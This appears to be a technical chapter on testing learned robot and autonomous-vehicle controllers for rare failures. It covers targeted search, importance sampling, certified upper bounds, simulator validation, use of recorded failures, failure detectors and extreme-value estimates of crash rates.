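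A buyer should ask how many new situations a site produces and whether anyone records them. Ten thousand hours at one workstation may contain fewer new situations than a week in 50 homes. The supplier can measure this by counting the types of situation that first appeared each month, along with the failures and human takeovers recorded in each. In the warehouse, routine operation might reveal that a new kind of shrink-wrap causes scanning errors. The developers can then buy a roll and stage the other 49 failures themselves.

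## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers of a finished controller search for conditions in which it fails and, separately, estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. The search does not provide the estimate, because the number of failures it finds depends on where the testers look. The warehouse robot fails in one test in five on a wet floor and in none on a dry one, but neither result by itself gives its failure rate in service, which is 1 in 10,000.

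### Searching near the boundary between success and failure

Tests are most informative where a small change in conditions turns success into failure. A robot that stops easily at walking pace on a dry floor will almost certainly do it again, so repeating that test adds little information.

Testers can vary a single condition in steps. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a simulated car that has to drive between two parked cars while testers narrow the gap. They record how often the driving agent commits to going through at each width, and the resulting curve shows where its behaviour changes. An overall driving score can hide this change because the agent can score higher by accepting infractions in exchange for progress. A search for low scores could therefore miss the widths at which it starts to do so.

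In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, varying eight conditions at once, including the object's friction, mass and shape, and the number of obstacles. Kim first spread 10,000 runs evenly over the permitted ranges, and the arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. Kim then divided each continuous condition's range into ten bins and selected those with success rates between 30% and 70%. Kim placed another 10,000 runs where the selected ranges overlapped, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects, and the arm succeeded in 63.9%. As with the J-turn grid, neither figure predicts how often the controller would succeed in service.

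The second stage found fewer failures than the first, but its purpose was to show more precisely where they begin. Kim fitted a model to the results and obtained a formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. A 50-gram object needs a coefficient of 0.41, and a 1-kilogram object needs 0.82. Above about 1.4 kilograms the formula requires more than 1.2, the highest value tested. The second stage improved the model only modestly. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%, and the extra data alone may explain some of that gain.

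The work comes from the company AgentAI, and the arm's controller was a hand-written script. A more reliable controller would need a different band of success rates. The warehouse robot succeeds on 80% of wet runs, so a search limited to 30–70% would never return to wet floors. Each bin also averages over all the other conditions, which can hide a failure that happens only when three of them occur together.

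If testers can measure how close a run came to failure, they can approach a rare failure in stages. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving systems, describes one such technique, subset simulation. Suppose the robot stops with less than 50 centimetres to spare on one run in ten. On one in ten of those runs it has less than 20 centimetres to spare, and on one in ten of these it makes contact. The probability of contact is then 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000, and testers can estimate each factor from a few hundred runs. They produce the runs for each later stage by slightly changing the most dangerous runs from the previous one. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, but that these become difficult when many conditions vary at once.

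### Learning from weaker controllers

A reliable controller may produce too few failures to guide a search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by studying earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. One of their controllers, trained for 300,000 runs to keep a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs. Even a random test of 300,000 runs, as long as training itself, would have had a 6.5% chance of missing every fall.

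Earlier versions of the controller fell much more often, and the researchers used those falls to train a predictor of the probability of a fall from any starting posture. They then drew many postures at random, ran the finished controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The search took a median of 33 runs. This reduced the time needed to find a fall from 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

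The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Tests of an early warehouse robot that never exceeds walking pace can show which floors are slippery, but not where a faster successor will skid on a bend. Simply repeating the starting postures that had caused falls in training was less reliable and found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers.

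### Weighting the results back to real frequencies

To estimate a failure rate, testers can still test rare conditions more often than they occur, provided that they correct for having done so. This is importance sampling:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of tests, xᵢ stands for the conditions in test i, and cᵢ is 1 if the system failed and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of those conditions in service, p, divided by their probability in the test plan, q.

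Suppose that the warehouse testers toss a coin before each of 500 tests and wet the floor if it lands heads. In service the floor is wet on 1 run in 2,000, so each wet test has a weight of

0.0005/0.5 = 0.001,

and each dry test has a weight of 0.9995/0.5, or almost 2. About 250 tests are wet, and the robot fails in about 50 of them. The estimate is

50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001,

or 1 failure in 10,000 runs, which is correct.

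The estimate is also fairly precise. The weighted result of a single test is 0.001 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.001² − 0.0001² = 9 × 10⁻⁸ and its standard deviation is 0.0003. Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of about 0.13 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 runs for the same precision.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling with their failure predictor. The most efficient plan, they show, draws each starting condition in proportion to its real frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If one posture leads to a fall 100 times as often as another, the plan over-represents it only tenfold. Their median results for finding a failure, and the number of runs needed to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, were:

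| Simulated system | Task | Random runs | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Racing car | find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Racing car | estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |

Targeting saved much less work in estimating how often failures occur than in searching for them, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure the system has.

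### Errors that the standard error does not show

The weights depend on exposure figures that the testers must get from other sources, such as maintenance logs. Suppose the warehouse log missed most of the leaks and the floor is actually wet on 1 run in 400. Each wet test should then have a weight of 0.005, and the true failure rate is 5 in 10,000. The testers would still report 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.13. They would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of five because they underestimated the exposure by that factor, and running more tests with the same weights would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. A test report should therefore give the failure rate for the highest plausible exposure as well as for the best estimate.

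Hazards missing from the list are a worse problem. Suppose that low sun through the loading door blinds the robot's camera on 1 run in 2,000, and that the robot fails on half of those runs. This raises the true failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3.5 in 10,000. If the testers work in a closed hall with no sunlight, their estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 however many tests they run.

Testing in the working warehouse usually doesn't correct the estimate. About 250 of the 500 tests are dry, and the chance that the sun causes a failure in at least one of them is only 6%. The other 94% of the time, the testers again report about 1 in 10,000 with a small standard error. When a sun failure does occur, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 41 in 10,000. The method is unbiased, since the average over many repetitions of all 500 tests is the correct 3.5 in 10,000, but almost every set of 500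 tests gives an estimate that is much too low.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that importance sampling can seriously underestimate the failure rate of AI-driven physical systems without any diagnostic sign. The choice of test conditions adds to this risk. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of simulation-based search generally choose the scenario parameters themselves instead of deriving them from crash records. The search then explores those parameters thoroughly and leaves everything else fixed.

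### A guaranteed upper bound

Part of the remedy is to keep some ordinary tests in the plan and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that allows for failures the targeted tests may have missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They use a more realistic simulation to test a region of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe.

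Their first step is to find where failures are likely. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction. This surrogate model is cheap to evaluate, so it can guide the choice of expensive simulations. Most of the time, the software picks the point with the lowest score

|m − 0.5| − κσ,

where m is the predicted result on a scale from 0 (success) to 1 (failure), σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 2, a point on the predicted boundary (m = 0.5) with an uncertainty of 0.05 scores −0.1. A point with m = 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores −0.2, so the software tests it first. Now and then it picks a point at random instead, in case the surrogate has overlooked a region.

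The researchers then draw a simple shape around the region where the surrogate predicts failure. They take a share α of the tests from this shape and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so the weight of any test is at most W = 1/(1 − α). The ordinary tests also make it possible to find failures just outside the predicted region, which would otherwise have no chance of appearing.

With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

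Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average of the N weighted results and V is their sample variance. The second term allows for scatter in the results, and the third for failures with large weights that the tests may have missed.

The coin-toss plan in the warehouse is such a mixture, with α close to 0.5 and W close to 2. For 500 tests at 95% confidence, the estimate is 0.01% but the bound is 3.5%. Nearly all of the bound comes from the third term. This is reasonable because 250 dry tests without a failure cannot rule out a dry-floor failure rate of 1%, and nearly every run in service is on a dry floor. The log of 20,000 runs provides far more evidence about dry floors, but the formula doesn't use it.

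To bring the bound down to 1.5 in 10,000, the testers would need about 350,000 mixed tests, roughly twice as many as with ordinary sampling. The mixture needs fewer tests only when they want a bound very close to the true rate. For a bound of 1.1 in 10,000, it needs about 1.8 million tests, while ordinary sampling needs about 3 million. Running this many tests is practical in a fast simulator but not on a warehouse floor.

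In their first trial, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another car without hitting it. They calculated which starting conditions should be safe if the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, then let it brake at only 3. Collisions occurred from a thin strip of starting conditions along the edge of the supposedly safe region. The simulator was fast enough to run 100 million ordinary samples, which put the probability of a collision at 0.845%. Ten times as many tests made the gap between the new bound and this figure about ten times smaller. With ordinary sampling, the same increase made the gap only about three times smaller, and the gap fluctuated more. Changing the share of targeted tests made almost no difference.

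In the second trial, a simulated four-rotor drone had to get above 0.92 metres within a second and stay below 1.5 metres for five seconds. Twelve numbers described its starting state. The surrogate missed some failures, so the researchers took only 15% of the tests from the region where it predicted failures. After a million tests, their bound on the failure rate at 99.9999% confidence was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. The new bound was closer, but a difference of 0.05 percentage points would change few people's decisions.

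Neither controller was learned, and both failure rates were around 1%, far too high for a road vehicle. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it applies to learned ones too. DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the paper's co-authors, sets out the assumptions behind the method's guarantee in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The simulator must resemble the real system closely enough, and the assumed operating distribution must be appropriate. In the two trials, the researchers chose a uniform distribution and a truncated bell curve for convenience, so the percentages don't describe any real car or drone.

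### Verifying learned controllers over a region

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies a simpler test to neural networks that balance a pole on a moving cart or fly a quadrotor. Software simulates runs from starting states drawn at random from a region. If every run stays within the safety limits and reaches a set performance level, the researchers conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would fail to do so. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459 runs without a failure to support that conclusion.

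If a run fails, the software adds its starting state to the training set, retrains the controller and restarts verification. Once a controller passes, the software enlarges the region and repeats the process. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified starting region for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these ratios refer to volume, the difference comes from the number of dimensions in the state, which is four for the cart and twelve for the quadrotor. Both regions would then have grown by about 57% per dimension on average.

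Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning failed the same verification. In the original, smaller regions, they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of runs with the cart and in 5.3% to 47.6% with the quadrotor. Their training scores had levelled off at similar values, so the scores did not reflect these differences.

The guarantee applies to starting states drawn evenly from the region, but a real drone starts from some states far more often than others. If the failures fill 1% of the region but one flight in five begins there, the drone fails on 20% of its flights. Dietrich and colleagues can account for this by using the real distribution of starting states as p. They also target their tests, which matters more as the required failure rate falls. Random testing would need about 46,000 runs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in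 10,000.

Repeated verification also raises the chance of accepting a controller that exceeds the 1% limit. A controller that just exceeds it has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If training produces 50 such controllers in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for this. Developers could avoid the problem by testing the final controller once more on new starting states and not retraining it afterwards.

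### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Road traffic is harder to sample than starting states because other drivers make new decisions throughout a run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create danger at selected moments. Most vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic, but occasionally one becomes more likely than a real driver to cut in or brake hard.

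The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all these decisions. If a run contains two manoeuvres that the simulator made 100 times more likely than they are in real traffic, its weight is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000.

Almost all driving is uneventful, which makes it hard for the simulated drivers to learn when a manoeuvre matters. The researchers therefore removed every safe moment from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

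On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre runs in the hostile traffic and 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic, about 20,000 times less often. After weighting, the two estimates agreed, as did the proportions of different crash types. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed an average of 91,000 hostile runs instead of 190 million natural ones. At a simulated roundabout, they needed 3,760 instead of 8.9 million.

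A more hostile environment did not always give a better estimate. In one version, the simulated drivers learned from data they had produced while becoming more aggressive. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the crash rate estimated from the resulting environment was too low.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The tests included the car's brakes, steering and software, but could not check whether its cameras and laser scanners would detect physical vehicles.

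The same group has since developed this work into a proposal for independent testing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine the weighted crash-rate test with predefined exercises that resemble a driving test. They include the exercises because failures also happen in routine driving, and cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

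That finding is a good reason to keep testing ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions make up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, a mile driven in them is 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile.

### Checking a simulator against reality

A simulated failure rate holds in service only if the simulator reproduces how often each condition occurs, how the machine and its surroundings respond, and what the sensors would report. The simulator must also judge failure by the rule used in service. If the simulated warehouse floor has too much grip, the robot may slide on 5% of simulated wet runs instead of the real 20%. Even with correct weights, importance sampling then gives a failure rate of 0.25 in 10,000, which is too low.

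Testers can detect such an error by performing the same runs in the simulator and in reality. Suppose the robot fails on 5% of 10,000 simulated wet runs. The testers then do 100 real wet runs and simulate each of them. If the robot fails 19 times in reality and 4 times in the simulator, the simulator underestimates the failure rate by 15 percentage points. Adding this to the original 5% gives a corrected wet-floor failure rate of 20%.

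*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, uses a similar correction to decide where to test next. Failures found in a simulator often do not occur on the real system, so the method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to estimate how reliable the simulator is in each region. In driving, manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, but this result doesn't provide a failure rate.

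Results from one simulator may not hold in another. Kim tested a vision-language-action model that had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a benchmark in one simulator, and it failed in all 68 runs in another. Kim describes the other conditions as identical, but the 68 runs used industrial scenarios instead of the benchmark's tasks, so the simulator may not be the only cause.

The trials by Curcio and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Quadrotor controllers that had passed verification for the original, smaller region all failed to complete the course in a more realistic simulator. The drone may have left the verified region, in which case the certificate would be correct but of little use. The two final learned controllers and a conventional one then performed about equally well in the realistic simulator but differed clearly on the physical drone. With a powerful fan blowing, the conventional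 controller failed, while the learned ones finished the course.

For road traffic, researchers compare the simulation with accident statistics. *TeraSim* (2025) adjusts how often dangerous events arise until the simulated accident rate matches the real one. An earlier version of the proposal by Liu and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also compares the types of crash. This matters because a simulator with too many rear-end collisions and too few side impacts could still have the right total accident rate.

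Even a simulator that passes both checks has only reproduced crashes among human drivers. An autonomous car may brake where a person would not, and the crash statistics do not show how the driver behind would react. Testers also cannot verify a very low failure rate directly, because real failures are too rare to count, which is why they use a simulator. They can verify parts of the simulator, such as braking distances, sensor readings and the reactions of other drivers in common situations, and should check most carefully the parts on which the simulated failures depend.

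### What generated scenes can establish

Conventional driving simulators depend heavily on recordings from the road. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that depends less on them. According to Waymo (2026), it adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, an AI model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, and produces matching camera and laser-scanner data for events as unusual as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. A spokeswoman told TTNews that the simulator lets the company explore situations its fleet has never directly observed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reported that the fleet had by then driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles, and billions more in simulation.

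Engineers can use such scenes to search for failures. If the car drives towards a generated elephant, they may have found one, and they can vary the animal's position, the light and the speed to find out where the failure begins. They then need to check that the car is reacting to the elephant and not to a flaw in the generated images.

A successful run is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the car coped with the model's version of an elephant, which may move or reflect laser light differently from a real one. The fleet has no recordings of the situations in which generated scenes would be most useful, so engineers cannot check those scenes directly. They could instead keep some recorded situations out of the model's training data, generate scenes of them, and compare the car's behaviour in the generated and recorded versions. Good agreement would make the unfamiliar scenes more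 credible but would not prove them accurate.

Generated scenes also contain no information about how often a car will encounter the situations they show. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, and people film elephants on roads because they are remarkable. The number of elephants in those videos, or in a million generated scenes, therefore can't be used to estimate p, the probability that a Waymo car will meet one. Without p, we can't weight the test result to include it in a failure rate.

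Sometimes a rough upper limit on how often a car meets a hazard is enough to bound the crashes it could cause. If wildlife and police records show that a car in a given city would meet an elephant less than once in a billion miles, then even a car that crashed every time would have at most 0.1 extra crashes per 100 million miles. Cars meet half-flooded underpasses and road workers holding stop signs far more often, but records of those encounters are harder to find.

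## Using recorded failures in validation

A recorded failure shows that a situation occurs in practice and that one version of the controller can fail in it. Testers can use such records to check new versions, simulators and failure detectors, to correct the list of hazards, and to estimate how often near misses turn into crashes. Each use requires different details of what happened.

### What to record

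Robot developers often discard failed runs or label them only coarsely, according to Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of data for robot learning. They recommend recording what led up to the failure, when it began, its type and cause, how the robot and objects moved, any attempt at recovery, and the final outcome. A record of one slide by the warehouse robot might look like this:

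| Part of the record | Example | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-up | five seconds of sensor data; 2 metres per second; 28 kg load; wet floor | recreate the situation for a new version |
| Onset | robot starts braking 0.60 metres before its stopping line but needs 1.02 | measure how early a detector raised the alarm |
| Type and cause | late braking on a slippery surface | update the hazard list |
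| State changes | robot slides 0.42 metres past the line; bin shifts forward | compare a simulated slide with the real one |
| Recovery attempt | robot releases the brakes and applies them again | find out whether the attempt helped |
| Outcome | robot touches the shelving; no damage | apply the definition of failure and judge severity |

The recorded cause of a failure is usually somebody's interpretation, so the record should include the evidence for it. In *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI model writes failure records from video. Each record includes the frames that support the diagnosis and a confidence level.

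Testers also need the software version and the number of successful runs under the same conditions. Forty slides in 200 wet runs give a failure rate of 20%, while forty in 4,000 give 1%.

### Failures missing from the record

People can record only the failures they notice. Suppose factory workers report that a robot arm dropped a part on 30 occasions. A program that searches the weight-sensor data also finds 30 drops, including 20, or two-thirds, of those the workers reported. If it found the same fraction of all drops, there were 45, and five are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the workers and the program miss drops independently. If both tend to miss drops of small parts, the true number is higher.

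When an operator takes over from a robot, testers can't see what the robot would have done next. Suppose a robot arm fails in 45 of 1,000 runs and an operator stops it in another 30. Without the operator, it would have failed in between 4.5% and 7.5% of runs. Leaving out the interrupted runs gives 4.6%, but this may be too low because operators probably step in when the risk is greatest. Testers can narrow the range by continuing each interrupted run in a simulator, or on the real machine with foam obstacles.

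The records also reflect the controller that was running at the time. A newer version may approach wet aisles slowly enough to avoid the recorded slides but fail where the old version never did. Old records can still be used to check for known problems, but finding new ones requires running the new version.

### Replaying failures against each new version

Before releasing an update, testers can repeat every known failure to check that old faults have not returned. Software engineers call this a regression test. For the warehouse robot, the procedure could be:

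1. Recreate the situation from several seconds before the onset. If the test begins when the robot is already sliding, it checks only recovery.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a pass, such as stopping before the line.
3. Run the new version several times, with small changes in speed, load and the position of the puddle.
4. Hold back the update if a fault that an earlier version had overcome returns.
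5. Keep cases that pass, because a later update may break them again.

A single pass is weak evidence that the failure is fixed. Testers need 14 independent repeats without a slide to rule out the old 20% failure rate at 95% confidence.

In the simplest form of replay, testers feed recorded sensor data into the new software. This can show whether the software recognises the puddle, but not whether the robot stops in time. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the remaining images no longer match where the robot would be. To test what happens after that point, testers need a simulator or a real wet floor.

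Car makers can use old recordings to shorten some road tests, as Betschinske and colleagues explain with the example of an automatic emergency brake. The car brakes needlessly when it wrongly predicts a collision and the software acts on that prediction. The rate of needless braking is therefore

false predictions per kilometre × share that lead to braking.

False predictions can be much more common than needless braking, so testers can measure their rate in fewer kilometres. They can then estimate the share of false predictions that leads to braking by running the current software on recordings from older cars. But they have to show that the old recordings produce the same distribution of false predictions as new ones would, or the estimate may be biased. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct values taken from earlier systems.

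Even if a version passes every replay, testers don't know its failure rate in service. The replays cover only situations where an earlier version failed, and retraining may have caused failures in other situations.

### Holding failures back from the repair

Suppose the warehouse fleet has recorded 40 slides in 200 wet runs. The developers retrain the controller on 30 of the slides and set 10 aside. The new version passes all 10 held-out cases. As with the ten wet runs earlier, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%.

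If the testers replayed all 40 cases and the robot passed them all, the same calculation would give 7%. That figure would be wrong, because the developers adjusted the controller until it handled 30 of those cases. Those 30 can show that the training worked on them, but independent evidence of the repair has to come from cases left out of training, just as verification data is kept from developers.

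F4R rebuilds each failure in a simulator, creates variations of the scene and trains the controller on them. Success in those scenes would show only that the controller had learned them, so Yu and colleagues tested the repair by running the robot on four real tasks. The robot succeeded in 90% of runs under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 71.25% for a controller retrained with the same budget on human demonstrations of the failed situations.

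The 26% bound applies only to situations like those in which the old version slid, which occurred in one wet run in five. If the repair left the other wet runs unaffected, the new version fails on at most 26% of that fifth, or about 5% of all wet runs. Testers have to check this assumption by repeating some wet runs that the old version completed successfully.

The held-out cases also have to resemble future ones. If the 40 slides came from eight leaks and the testers picked 10 slides at random, the developers would probably have trained on other slides from the same leaks. The testers should hold out whole leaks instead. Ten slides from two leaks could provide as few as two independent observations, which would raise the upper bound to 78%.

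If the new version fails a held-out case and the developers retrain on it, that case becomes training data and is no longer held out. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar rule for road tests. After a failure, the testers cannot just extend the test until the result looks acceptable. Depending on how severe the failure could have been, the developers have to modify the system and begin a new test. The warehouse testers can produce new cases by running the old version on fresh puddles. About 295 wet runs would yield the 59 slides they need to bring the bound down to 5%, and one robot can complete those runs in a day and a half.

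### Checking a simulator against real failures

Testers can check whether a simulator reproduces a recorded failure by starting it from the recorded lead-up and running the software version the robot was using. Because the real robot might not slide again in the same situation, they should repeat the test several times in the simulator and on the real floor, and compare how often the robot slides. They should also compare where it began to brake and how far it slid, because a simulator can match the real failure rate even when its failures have a different cause.

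A simulator also needs to be checked against recorded successes. If the simulated robot slid on every wet floor, the simulator would reproduce all 40 recorded failures, but it would also produce slides in the 160 wet runs that went well.

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how many real failures a simulator can miss. They used simulated results to predict where a robot arm with a learned controller would fail to push a T-shaped block into place, and where a small racing car with a conventional controller would leave its path. In 20 random trials on each machine, the predictions identified only 11% of the arm's failures (apparently one of nine) and 36% of the car's (apparently four of eleven).

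The simulator left out the limits of the arm's workspace and the sideways slip of the car's tyres at high speed. The researchers then added results from 20 runs on the real arm and 30 on the real car. They chose the later runs from conditions that their model predicted to be safe, since any undiscovered failures would be there. The new predictions identified 89% of the arm's failures and all of the car's. They also included one more false alarm than before among the arm's 11 apparently successful trials.

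A simulator that reproduces every recorded failure can still miss others, because the records came from situations in which the machine had already operated. Testers should therefore do some real runs in conditions where the simulator predicts success.

### Revising the hazard list and exposure estimates

After each failure, testers should check whether the conditions on their list explain it. If not, they need to add one that does and search the log for successful runs under the same condition. Without those runs, they cannot tell whether the condition is dangerous or merely common.

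Suppose that 10 of the 40 slides involved loads over 25 kilograms, which the robot carries on 1 run in 10. The 200 wet runs then included about 20 with heavy loads and 180 with lighter ones. The robot slid on 10 of the 20 heavy runs, or 50%, and 30 of the 180 lighter ones, or 17%. If load made no difference, the chance that 10 or more of the 40 slides would involve heavy loads would be about 1 in 200. The testers should therefore list "wet floor, heavy load" as a separate condition, with its own exposure and failure rate. They should then confirm the difference in new runs, because anyone who compares enough conditions will find an unusual pattern by chance.

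Public crash records can also suggest conditions to add to the list. Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, analysed crashes reported to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The edge cases more often involved unusual behaviour by the other party, people outside motor vehicles, road anomalies, or the automated system disengaging. A developer can turn each of these into a test. But crash records do not show how often cars meet these situations, because they leave out the times a car did so without crashing.

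### Measuring a failure detector

A failure detector monitors the controller during a run and raises an alarm so that a fallback can take over. Testers should set its alarm threshold first, then run it on failures and successes that they did not use to choose the threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- miss rate = failed runs without a timely alarm / all failed runs;
- false alarm rate = successful runs with an alarm / all successful runs.

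Developers can build a detector without any examples of failure. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents one called Sentinel. It monitors controllers that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so Sentinel can compare their predictions for the same moments. The controller may choose at random between two good routes, so Sentinel compares many samples from each plan instead of a single pair. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below that threshold.

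A robot can also follow a consistent plan that is wrong, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also gives video of the run to a vision-language model, which checks whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans detected only 44% of failures. The two methods together detected 93%, and the false alarm rate rose by 7%.

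Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten failed and ten successful runs:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing successive plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Judging progress from video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures across the simulated and real tasks. Some other detectors raise an alarm when a scene looks unfamiliar, which is a poor way to detect failure because the robot may still succeed. In one simulated task with unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded in 41% of runs, but three of these detectors raised an alarm in every successful run.

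Agia proves that comparing plans keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit, provided that new successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. There is no such limit on missed failures, and Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones. Kim and colleagues recommend separating formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence in robot safety claims. Under that division, the evidence that Sentinel catches failures is empirical and comes from trials.

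Testing therefore still requires failures, even if developers did not need them to build the detector. If the detector catches ten out of ten failures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. Lowering that bound below 1% would take 299 independent failures without a miss, and the warehouse fleet would need about 150 days of ordinary operation to produce that many. A single robot on a floor that testers keep wet would slide 299 times in about a week, but the result would apply only to slides.

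False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Sentinel raised one false alarm in ten runs. If that rate held in the warehouse, the fleet would have about 2,000 false alarms a day and only two real failures. With so few runs, the result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

The alarm must also come early enough to be useful. Agia counts a failure as caught if the alarm comes at any point in the run. In the chair test, Sentinel took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure, and the video model used in the experiments took about 14 seconds to answer a query. In that time, the warehouse robot would travel 28 metres at 2 metres per second. For wet floors, testers should count an alarm only if it comes while the robot is at least 1.02 metres before the stopping line.

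### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting them alone does not show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate that likelihood.

Engineers first choose a measure of how close a run came to a crash. Time to collision is the distance between two objects divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a method called peaks over threshold, which analyses every event beyond a chosen level of danger. The method fits a curve to those events and extends it to a time to collision of zero, which represents a crash. If T is the threshold, the probability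 that a near miss becomes a crash is

(1 + ξT/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ measures how widely the near misses spread beyond the threshold, and ξ determines the shape of the curve. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−T/σ). When ξ is negative, the curve ends at a finite value, and if it ends before the crash point, the estimated probability of a crash is zero.

Suppose that the warehouse fleet has ten near misses with people each day, using a threshold of 2 seconds, and that σ is 0.5 seconds:

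| Shape ξ | Crashes per near miss | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 5.5 days |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 17 days |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 10 months |
| −0.25 | 0 | no crashes |

With 100 independent near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish neighbouring rows. An assessor should therefore ask for the confidence interval on the crash rate as well as the best estimate.

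Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied the theory to field data from Volvo cars. They measured danger with the Brake Threat Number, which compares the braking a car needs to avoid a collision with the braking it has available. From the near-collisions they estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. An estimate of this kind depends on several assumptions:

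- The near misses are independent. Ten alarms in one traffic jam should count as one event.
- The threshold is high enough for the fitted curve to describe the most dangerous events, but low enough to leave sufficient data. Wu and colleagues select it by optimising several criteria together.
- The software, roads and traffic stay similar to those in the data.
- The measure rises steadily as a crash approaches. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measure strongly affects the conclusions.
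- Crashes happen in the same way as the recorded near misses, only more severely.

Betschinske and colleagues rate the threats to the validity of extreme value analysis from minor to serious, and call their ratings subjective. The final estimate is also difficult to check against real crashes. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) used a 250,000-kilometre field test to examine the precision of such estimates. At the US rate of reported crashes used by RAND, cars would average 0.3 crashes over that distance, so a test of this length cannot confirm a crash rate by counting collisions.

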